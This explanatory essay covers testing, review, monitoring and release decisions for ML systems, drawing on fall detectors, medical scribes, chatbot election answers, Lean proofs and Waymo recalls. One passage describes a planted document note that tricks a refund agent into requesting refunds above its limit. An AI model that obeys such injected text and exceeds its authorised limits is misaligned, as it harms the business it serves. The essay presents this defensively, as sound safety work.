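Software can at least mark the decisions it is unsure about. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, added green and red flags to a model that recognises people's activities. The researchers present the method as suitable for many everyday systems, including smart homes, but they tested it on motion data from phones and watches. Each prediction goes through up to three checks:

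1. A network tries to reconstruct the sensor signal after part of it has been hidden. A large error means a red flag.
2. The software measures the distance between the signal's features and the nearest cluster of training examples. A large distance means a red flag.
3. The model makes 100 predictions with dropout. If they vary a lot, the flag is red, and otherwise it is green.

The researchers set each threshold so that 99% of familiar examples would pass. They counted a flag as correct if it was green on a right prediction or red on a wrong one.

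| Correct flags | New activity | New person | New dataset | Familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| Distance | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 80.3% |
| Dropout | 20.9% | 73.9% | 39.9% | 80.6% |
| All three | 78.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 78.7% |

Combining the checks worked best on the new activity and the new dataset, and no single check did well everywhere. The new activity was running, which the model had no category for, so all its predictions were wrong. The score for running is therefore the share of predictions that got a red flag. Dropout alone missed almost 80% of them. The "new person" column is weak evidence because it comes from one person.

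The results on familiar data are harder to accept. The researchers report that the model is more than 95% accurate on this data, so a flag that was always green would be correct just as often, and far more often than the three checks together. The numbers are also inconsistent. Three thresholds that each pass 99% of familiar examples should turn the flag red on at most about 3% of them, which would leave at least 92% of the flags correct. The researchers may have measured accuracy differently in the two places, but without an explanation it is hard to say how useful the flags are.

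A system that makes one prediction every ten seconds, with 78.7% of its flags correct, would show about 1,800 incorrect flags a day. The researchers could identify incorrect flags because each recording had a label for the activity. A family at home has no such labels, so it could not tell which red flags were justified.

### Scribes that listen to medical visits

A medical scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor reads and signs every draft, whereas nobody checks every output of the watch. The doctor's corrections are a convenient but imperfect measure of the scribe's errors.

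Suppose an auditor compares 200 draft notes with recordings of the visits and finds ten with an error that could affect treatment. The doctors corrected six of them before signing. A count of corrections would put the error rate at 3%, but 5% of the drafts were wrong. The four uncorrected errors remain in 2% of the signed notes, which would be about 400 faulty notes a year in a clinic with 20,000 annual visits. This estimate is rough, since four errors in 200 give a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%.

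Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. A doctor may spot an invented drug in a draft note but miss an omitted allergy, because the note still reads well without it. Doctors may also make fewer corrections over time, either because the drafts have improved or because the doctors have stopped reading them closely. Only comparing the drafts with the recordings can show which, so a clinic that deletes its recordings before an audit loses the evidence.

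A randomised trial can compare doctors who use an AI scribe with doctors who don't. The time they spend on notes is easy to measure because the records software logs it. Saving time is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the notes are accurate. To compare accuracy, auditors have to check notes from both groups against recordings, since doctors also make mistakes in the notes they write themselves. The auditors should not know which notes came from the scribe, and they should count harmful omissions separately from harmless changes of wording.

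### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, an Omnilert gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Maryland mistook a student's crisp packet for a weapon. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the system issued an alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and police searched the student.

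The principal had not seen the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News, which describes a report by the state's inspector general for education. The report recommended reviewing how many people receive the alerts and training school executives and police to use the system. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received this alert, ten of them police.

The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed. That is a reasonable description if the software's job is to flag possible weapons for people to review. But what happened to the student also depended on the reviewers, the principal and the police. A tester who scored only the image classifier would record one false alarm, and one who scored only the review would record a success. To detect the failure, a tester would have to follow the alert until everyone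 who received it had stopped acting on it.

The district has had thousands of alerts since it bought the system in 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Even a dependable review process will sometimes fail at that volume. If one in 1,000 cancelled alerts still led to a police response, 5,000 cancelled alerts would produce about five such incidents.

These figures don't show the system's sensitivity, because nobody searches every student and the school can't count the guns that passed a camera without an alert. Staged tests with replica guns would help if they included poor light and partly hidden weapons. Outsiders will also struggle to compare schools. Maryland is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection, but the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) explains that state law protects information about individual schools, so the published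 reports will leave it out. There may be good security reasons for this, but students did not choose to take part, and they can't find out how often the system is wrong at their own school.

### Testing the same product that people use

Chatbots respond only when prompted, so they aren't strictly ambient systems, but people use them in daily life with nobody checking the answers, and demand can rise suddenly. On the day of the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

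McQue's NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers varied widely by chatbot. It was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

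Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the research through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Programmers use this interface to build their own products with the model. The public chatbot may add instructions, web searches or links to official information. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a ChatGPT feature that provides registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. OpenAI announced on 20 October that the feature was live in the US, so answers from earlier that month may have come from a different product than the one voters used on election day.

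An article in the Las Vegas Sun describes a January 2024 test in which about 50 experts put election questions to five models through developer interfaces. The experts rated half the answers inaccurate. The article notes that such interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

Innovating for the Public Good reported that Claude's answers through the two interfaces were comparable. The strength of this evidence depends on how many questions were compared. With 50 questions and an error rate of one in three, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so a safeguard that cut the rate to 20% could easily go unnoticed.

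Testers can compare a chatbot's developer and public versions more precisely by asking both the same questions on the same day. Suppose they ask 300 questions. Both versions get the same 60 wrong, the developer version alone gets another 40 wrong, and the public version alone gets another 10 wrong, so the error rates are 33% for the developer version and 23% for the public one. Only the 50 questions on which the results differ help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10, in either direction, would occur by chance only about once in 40,000 tests. The testers should report 23% as the public chatbot's error rate. The 33% is still useful to companies that build products on the developer interface, since their customers may also lack the public chatbot's safeguards.

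Testers could check each answer against the deadlines that election officials publish. A voter who relied on a wrong answer might discover the mistake only at the polling place, and the company would probably never hear about it.

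## Adding checks, backups and human review

Engineers can sometimes build a dependable system around an unreliable model by adding a part that stops the model's mistakes from taking effect. This works well when the added part detects every mistake, but poorly when it tends to miss the same things the model does.

### Exact checkers

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that the checker has accepted a correct answer is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

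An almost perfect checker is much less useful when the model is usually wrong. If the checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, and 10,000 attempts produce 100 accepted right answers, they also produce about 10 accepted wrong ones, so about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong.

Mathematics has nearly exact checkers, such as Lean, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, whoever or whatever wrote it. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The result came with a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

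The remaining risk is that the statement proved is not the one intended. Suppose someone wants a list-sorting program and asks for a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement behind OpenAI's proof. The statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper's main theorem. That limit is still enough to refute ETH. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, so the theorem doesn't help anyone who wants a faster program.

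Anthropic published its own refutation. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, with no mechanical check of the match. Lean can check the formal proof without that comparison, but readers need it to be confident that the two versions agree. People can make the comparison themselves with far less work than reading a whole proof. For example, in the release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader would have to check 12 formal statements rather than 249 pages.

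The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of that theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Earlier proofs did not necessarily rely on the bug, and anyone can recheck them on a repaired version.

### Limits and fallback controllers

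Ordinary software has simpler exact checks. A type check can reject a command that sets a lamp to 21 degrees or addresses a device that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when the user meant a different lamp.

A transaction limit restricts the damage from mistakes without having to detect them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a note planted in a document tricks the agent into requesting a refund above its limit. The designers then add a check on the payment server, where nothing the model writes can change it. The check doesn't make the model any harder to trick, but when testers force 60 requests above the limit, none goes through.

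The server has to limit the total refunded each day as well as the size of each refund. An agent restricted to $100 per refund can still lose $5,000 by issuing 50 wrong ones.

A machine that moves can have a simple fallback controller alongside a complex learned one. The learned controller normally drives, while a monitor checks whether the machine could still stop in time. When the margin gets too small, the fallback controller takes over and brakes. Engineers then have to show that the monitor, the switch and the brakes are reliable, which is much easier than showing that the learned controller is.

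Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to switch controllers and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 1 metre before braking and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking, so the switch to the simple controller must begin at least 3 metres from an obstacle. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the distance rises to 5 metres, and a robot that starts switching at 3 metres will hit the obstacle. The guarantee also depends on the sensor detecting the obstacle.

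A fallback needs a safe action to take. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway signalling around Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if the programs' outputs differed. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but the Airbus A310 could land safely without its computerised flap control, so a lasting difference between two programs' outputs disconnected that system. Neither arrangement helps when both programs produce the same wrong output.

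Many open tasks have no exact checker. Software can confirm that a dose in a medical note is within the permitted range, but it can't detect from the note alone that the scribe left out an allergy the patient mentioned. It also can't determine whether a summary is fair or how much warmer the living room should be. For these tasks, engineers usually rely on a second opinion from another model or a person.

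### Why two reviewers are worth less than they seem

Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the formula used earlier for two steps of an agent's task gives

0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 1.7%.

The second reviewer catches 95% of all errors, but only about two-thirds of those the first reviewer missed. As a result, almost seven times as many errors get past both reviewers as would if their misses were independent.

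Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. After every version passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

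The versions were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, while Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that independent failures would have produced 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Careful specification did not prevent the shared mistakes. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so the overlap didn't come from sharing a teacher.

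In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 versions in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

Voting still helped. Single versions failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three deciding by majority vote failed on an average of 131. But one version accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173, which means much of the improvement came from outvoting that version.

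About two-thirds of the three-agent groups never failed. The rest failed on an average of 416 inputs each, mostly because of one widespread mistake. When asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle containing them. The majority vote couldn't correct this mistake when at least two of a group's three agents made it.

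### Why independence can't be shown for very rare failures

Knight and Leveson's programs failed often enough for researchers to count the shared failures. Butler and Finelli show why researchers cannot count them in software as reliable as an aircraft needs.

Three programs that each run once a second and fail on one input in a million can be combined by majority vote. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about once in 10,000 years. If all three always failed on the same inputs, the vote would be wrong about once every 12 days, as often as a single program, so the whole improvement comes from assuming independence.

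A long test can't confirm that the programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in ten million hours. If the programs failed independently, shared failures would be over 300 times rarer. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no shared failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Tests can reveal strong dependence, but ruling out the small amount that matters takes as long as testing the complete system to the aircraft standard, which is far too long.

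Physical backups are easier to justify because engineers can give two processors separate power supplies and shield them from each other, which removes known causes of shared breakdowns. They have no comparable way to separate the reasoning of two programmers, or of two models trained on much the same text.

### Shared errors among language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Under the correction used earlier for grouped test requests, the nine models provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes.

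When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of unanimous decisions. The panel scored 72.0% overall, and its best member scored 71.8%.

By the same measure, human labellers had the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes. This suggests people add more variety than another model would, but the comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. A mistake most of them made would have counted as correct.

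*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, at 84.3% compared with 90.5%. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But identifying the best model takes labelled questions, and a team without any might still prefer a vote to picking a model at random.

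Models from different companies can still accept the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of models on whether claims were true, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as how different the two models were.

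All available models get some of the same problems wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, could therefore score at most 94.8%. Some of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong.

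*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors. Faulty answer keys may contribute to this result, because as models improve, questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of the ones they are marked wrong on.

Developers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, both models have accepted at least 6% of the false claims. The true figure may be higher, because the test can't distinguish models that both accept only the false claim from models that both accept only the true one.

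### What weakens human review

A person can bring knowledge that a model lacks. For example, human Go players easily see the ring of stones that defeats KataGo. But people who review a model's work don't judge it independently, because they see its answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments where people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and the system's explanations did not reliably prevent this. In the earlier calculation, automation bias raises the correlation between the model's errors and the reviewer's.

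Rare errors make reviewing harder. If one output in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and gets almost no feedback that anything is wrong. Time pressure also makes reviewing harder. A reviewer with 480 cases in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, which may be enough to see that a medical note reads well but not to compare it with a recording.

Kasneci and Kasneci call human review "fictional" when the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. They recommend giving reviewers a minimum time for each safety-critical decision and access to the original evidence, and requiring them to justify important decisions in their own words. Reviewers also need the power to change the outcome. At Kenwood High School, police searched a student even though safety staff had cancelled the gun alert.

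### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A high approval rate can mean that the model is good or that the reviewers aren't reading its outputs. To find out which, testers insert known mistakes into ordinary work without telling the reviewers where they are. They count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any the reviewers miss before they do harm.

Suppose reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors, a catch rate of 62% with a 95% interval from about 52% to 71%. If they also find 31 genuine errors among 10,000 outputs, the outputs probably contained about 31/0.62 = 50, and the reviewers missed about 19. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. Planting only invented drugs in medical notes, and no omissions, which are harder to spot, would overstate the reviewers' catch rate.

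Testers also have to avoid changing the reviewers' behaviour. If one output in 200 is normally wrong and testers plant an error in one case in ten, reviewers see errors about 21 times as often as usual and may become more alert. Planting an error in one case in 200 only doubles the rate, but collecting 100 planted errors takes 20,000 reviews.

Srivastava would not count human oversight as a safeguard until someone has tested it this way at a realistic workload. The test should also count false interventions, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

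### When review helps and when it hurts

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's wrong answers but also changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is a, the accuracy after review is

0.97a + 0.6(1 − a).

| Model alone | After review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% |
| 95% | 95.2% |
| 98% | 96.3% |

This reviewer raises accuracy when the model is less than about 95.2% accurate and lowers it when the model is more accurate. A company that upgrades its model and keeps the same review process could therefore lower its final accuracy. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it removes are more serious than the ones it adds. With the 98% model, it removes about 12 errors per 1,000 cases and adds about 29, so a removed error would have to do at least two and a half times as much harm as an added one.

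People can contribute most when they have time, expertise and a reason to doubt the answer. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model proved that the number of pairs can reach n¹⁺ᵟ for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later established a value of 0.014 for δ. According to noze, OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it. Few organisations could give that much attention to each of the thousands of outputs a model produces in a day, so they have to choose which ones most need an expert.

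## Deciding on release and monitoring the system in use

Someone has to weigh the test results, backups and reviewers' catch rates together and decide whether a system is ready for use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector catches at least 90% of falls". Evidence is a fact that people can check, such as a test result. The argument is the reason for believing that the evidence supports the claim.

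### A short safety case for a fall detector

Suppose a company wants to sell the ceiling sensor described earlier to people who live alone and now wear a pendant with a call button. The company needs a standard for "acceptably safe". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes one option, which is to require that the new system be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, here the pendant. The company then divides that requirement into smaller claims.

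| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor detects at least 90% of falls | It caught 285 of 300 staged falls and 9 of 12 real ones | Real falls may be harder to detect |
| It gives at most one false alarm a month | 52 false alarms in 90 home-months, an upper limit of 0.73 a month | No test home had a large dog |
| Someone answers an alarm within five minutes | They did in 97 of 100 drills | Few drills took place at night |
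| The family learns within an hour if the sensor stops | They did in all 60 tests | Testers only unplugged it |

The weakest link is in the first row, because the company has no good argument that results from volunteers' staged falls apply to the falls of frail residents. The 12 real falls give a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 95%. If the true rate is 75%, a resident who falls gets a prompt answer about 73% of the time (0.75 × 0.97), rather than the 92% estimated from the staged falls. The company needs data from more real falls, because more staged ones would not fix this weakness.

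Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to make for AI systems. A traditional safety case relies on engineers knowing what the system can do before they test it, but developers often discover a model's abilities after training. The right answer may also be unknown, in which case developers have to argue for safety by comparing the system with an existing process that nobody ever certified. And if a company builds its product on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, so that the company's safety case describes an earlier version of the product.

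### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case have to argue that a system is safe, and critics think this encourages them to collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson made this criticism in 2011 and recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006 supports her view. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that decades of successful flying meant the aircraft was already safe.

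Defenders of safety cases reply that people who want to release a product are biased with or without one, and that a written argument at least gives a critic something to attack. This is persuasive only if there is a critic, so the company could pay an outside reviewer to look for flaws. It could also write beside each claim what observation would make it give the claim up. For the claim in the first row, that might be the sensor missing four of the first 25 real falls. Srivastava also grades evidence by how independent its source is and never counts an unresolved claim as safe, but acknowledges that a record can follow every rule and still describe an unsafe system.

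### Certification and evidence set by consequence

Two proposals from 2026 would make release decisions depend less on how well someone argues. Once a public authority has set the acceptable failure rate and the operating domain, Levy and Perl would use a statistical tool to test the model without access to its internals. The tool makes many small random changes to a known input and, for each changed version, records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It fits a bell curve to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross the threshold. A second tool averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error.

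On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough to check exactly, the estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The tool is useful, but it has to extrapolate to rare failures from a curve that may not fit, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. The margin of error is also wide because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs about 150 million inputs to give a margin of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, while the zero-failure bound needs 30,000 clean trials. Small changes to known inputs are also a poor substitute for new conditions. Adding noise to pictures of a road would not show how a car behaves after it has stopped for a school bus.

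Srivastava's framework, R-BED, starts from the harm a failure could do. It covers the whole configured system, including its prompts, tools and permissions, and breaks the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm.

If a refund agent makes a wrong refund request once in 1,000 cases, the server lets 5% of those requests through, and the average loss is $80, the expected loss is 0.4 cents per case. With the same model but no server check, it would be 8 cents. R-BED applies stricter rules where the possible harm is severe or irreversible, even if a safeguard makes it unlikely.

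Each piece of evidence in R-BED also lists the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the parts of the system it depends on. If the company rewrites the agent's prompt, it has to repeat the tests of the agent's behaviour but not the test of the server's check. It is hard to know what depends on what, especially inside a learned model.

The two proposals could work together, because certification gives a number for one component and R-BED gives a way to decide how much that number matters. Levy and Perl tried their certification method on an automatic braking system as a proof of concept. Srivastava has not validated R-BED's new parts in practice and lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

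### Releasing in stages

The company with the fall detector needs data on real falls, and it can collect this without relying on the sensor. In silent running, a new system makes decisions alongside the existing process but doesn't act on them. Residents keep their pendants, the sensor records its alarms, and staff compare these with pendant calls and a diary of falls. The trial can't be entirely silent, because staff should ring the resident if the sensor suggests that someone is on the floor and no pendant call follows.

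Silent running doesn't show how people respond to a system. Families might ignore its alarms, or residents might stop wearing the pendant because they trust the sensor. The company has to switch the system on for a small group to find out. A fault that affects one home in 100 has a 63% chance of appearing among the first 100 homes and a 95% chance among the first 300. The group should include hard cases, such as homes with dogs.

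The company can also limit use at first, for example to homes where a neighbour has a key. Limits are useful after release too. When Waymo recalled its driverless cars in 2026 over flooded roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA.

The company should set the threshold for withdrawing the sensor before each stage, because it is easy to find reasons to discount a failure after it happens. For example, if 100 residents each fall once a year on average, they will have about 25 falls in three months. The company could decide in advance to switch the sensor off if it misses four or more of them.

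| True share of falls missed | Chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 30% | 97% |

This rule lets a good detector through and stops a bad one, but a mediocre one has almost an even chance of passing, so the next stage also needs a threshold. The company also has to keep the old process working as a fallback and name who can switch the system off.

### Monitoring after release

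Monitoring the inputs is the easiest way to monitor a system because it doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. The fall detector's makers could track the share of readings that contain something moving close to the floor. If the share rises from 5% to 15%, residents may have bought robot vacuum cleaners, and the makers should test the sensor around some of them. With millions of readings, even a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% is statistically significant, so the alarm threshold should depend on how large a change must be to affect performance. Input monitoring also misses concept shift. For example, a request for the "nursery light" sounds the same after the baby changes rooms, but it now refers to a different light.

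To detect a change in the error rate, someone has to label a random sample of outputs. Suppose a scribe's drafts normally contain a serious error 2% of the time, and an auditor checks 300 a week against recordings. The auditor expects six errors and raises an alarm at 12 or more. If the error rate stays the same, there will still be a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate doubles, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off each week, so the auditor will detect the change in about two weeks on average. Detecting it would take much longer if the auditor checked only 30 drafts a week.

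Some outcomes take time to observe. If a hospital learns only after 30 days whether a discharged patient had to return, and the software changes every two weeks, the newest results come from a version no longer in use. Analysts therefore need to record which version was used for each patient. Results for recent patients also look too good, because some bad outcomes haven't happened yet, so analysts should compare only groups with the full 30 days of follow-up.

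Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to sample, but only if someone observes them. School buses in Austin, Texas, can have cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. A city without such cameras could have just as many violations and report almost none.

The makers should repeat their tests after every model update and look at individual cases as well as the average. If a new version corrects 40 of 2,000 test cases and breaks 25 others, its accuracy rises by 0.75 percentage points, but it also has 25 new failures that users don't know about. The makers should add each serious incident to the test set and keep some cases hidden from the developers so that they can't tune the model to them.

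### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped and then set off again too early. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and after the release it began to treat cars stopped for a school bus as if they were blocking the bus.

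Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. In another case, a car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus and past children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

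Austin's school district was not satisfied. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a memo of 20 November reporting five violations since 5 November, though some may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it thought its fixes were sufficient. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

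A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, an error by the person backing up the software. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

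On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

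The weekly rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following year contained roughly 36 weeks of school. If half the incidents fell in each period, the weekly rate would have dropped by 75%. But the fix was meant to end the behaviour, and the danger to a family at a bus stop is the same whether a car passes because of a bad prediction or a wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan. Waymo may have repaired the fault it found and still not met the requirement to stay stopped.

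### How many clean encounters would be enough?

By the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters, and 30,000 would show that they fail less than once in 10,000. If one violation occurred, it would take about 4,700 encounters to show that they fail less than once in 1,000.

Waymo hasn't said how often its cars meet a stopped school bus. In October 2025 its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If they met a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, that would be 200 encounters a week. At that rate, 3,000 encounters would take 15 weeks of term, and 30,000 would take about four school years. When Waymo filed its recall, 23 days after completing the fix, its cars would have had about 660 encounters. Even without a failure, those would only have shown a failure rate below about 1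 in 220. Simulation can supply many more encounters, but it would have missed the January incident unless someone had thought to simulate a remote worker making a mistake.

Citations give another estimate, with twelve in the 51 days from 25 September to 14 November, or about one every four days. At that rate, 13 days without a citation would be surprising, but it would take about 128 to show a tenfold drop. The period from the end of March to early November contains about 20 weeks of school, or 140 days, so Waymo's response is fairly good evidence of a large improvement, if police and schools were still issuing citations as readily as before. It is weak evidence that the November fix worked, because Waymo could have made other changes by March, and it doesn't justify the company's confidence in December.

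Agreeing on a withdrawal threshold in advance would have helped here. Waymo and the school district argued about whether to suspend service after the violations had happened, when each already had a position to defend. They could have agreed, for example, that three violations in a month would take the cars off the road during school runs until they had completed a stated number of encounters in testing without a violation.

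### Closed freeway lanes

A second fault recurred in a similar way. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, including seven cars that passed between the cones on 18 May. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software had failed to recognise the zone, had over-prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and began installing an update, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

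*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It has since recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and is keeping them off freeways as an interim remedy while it works on a permanent one.

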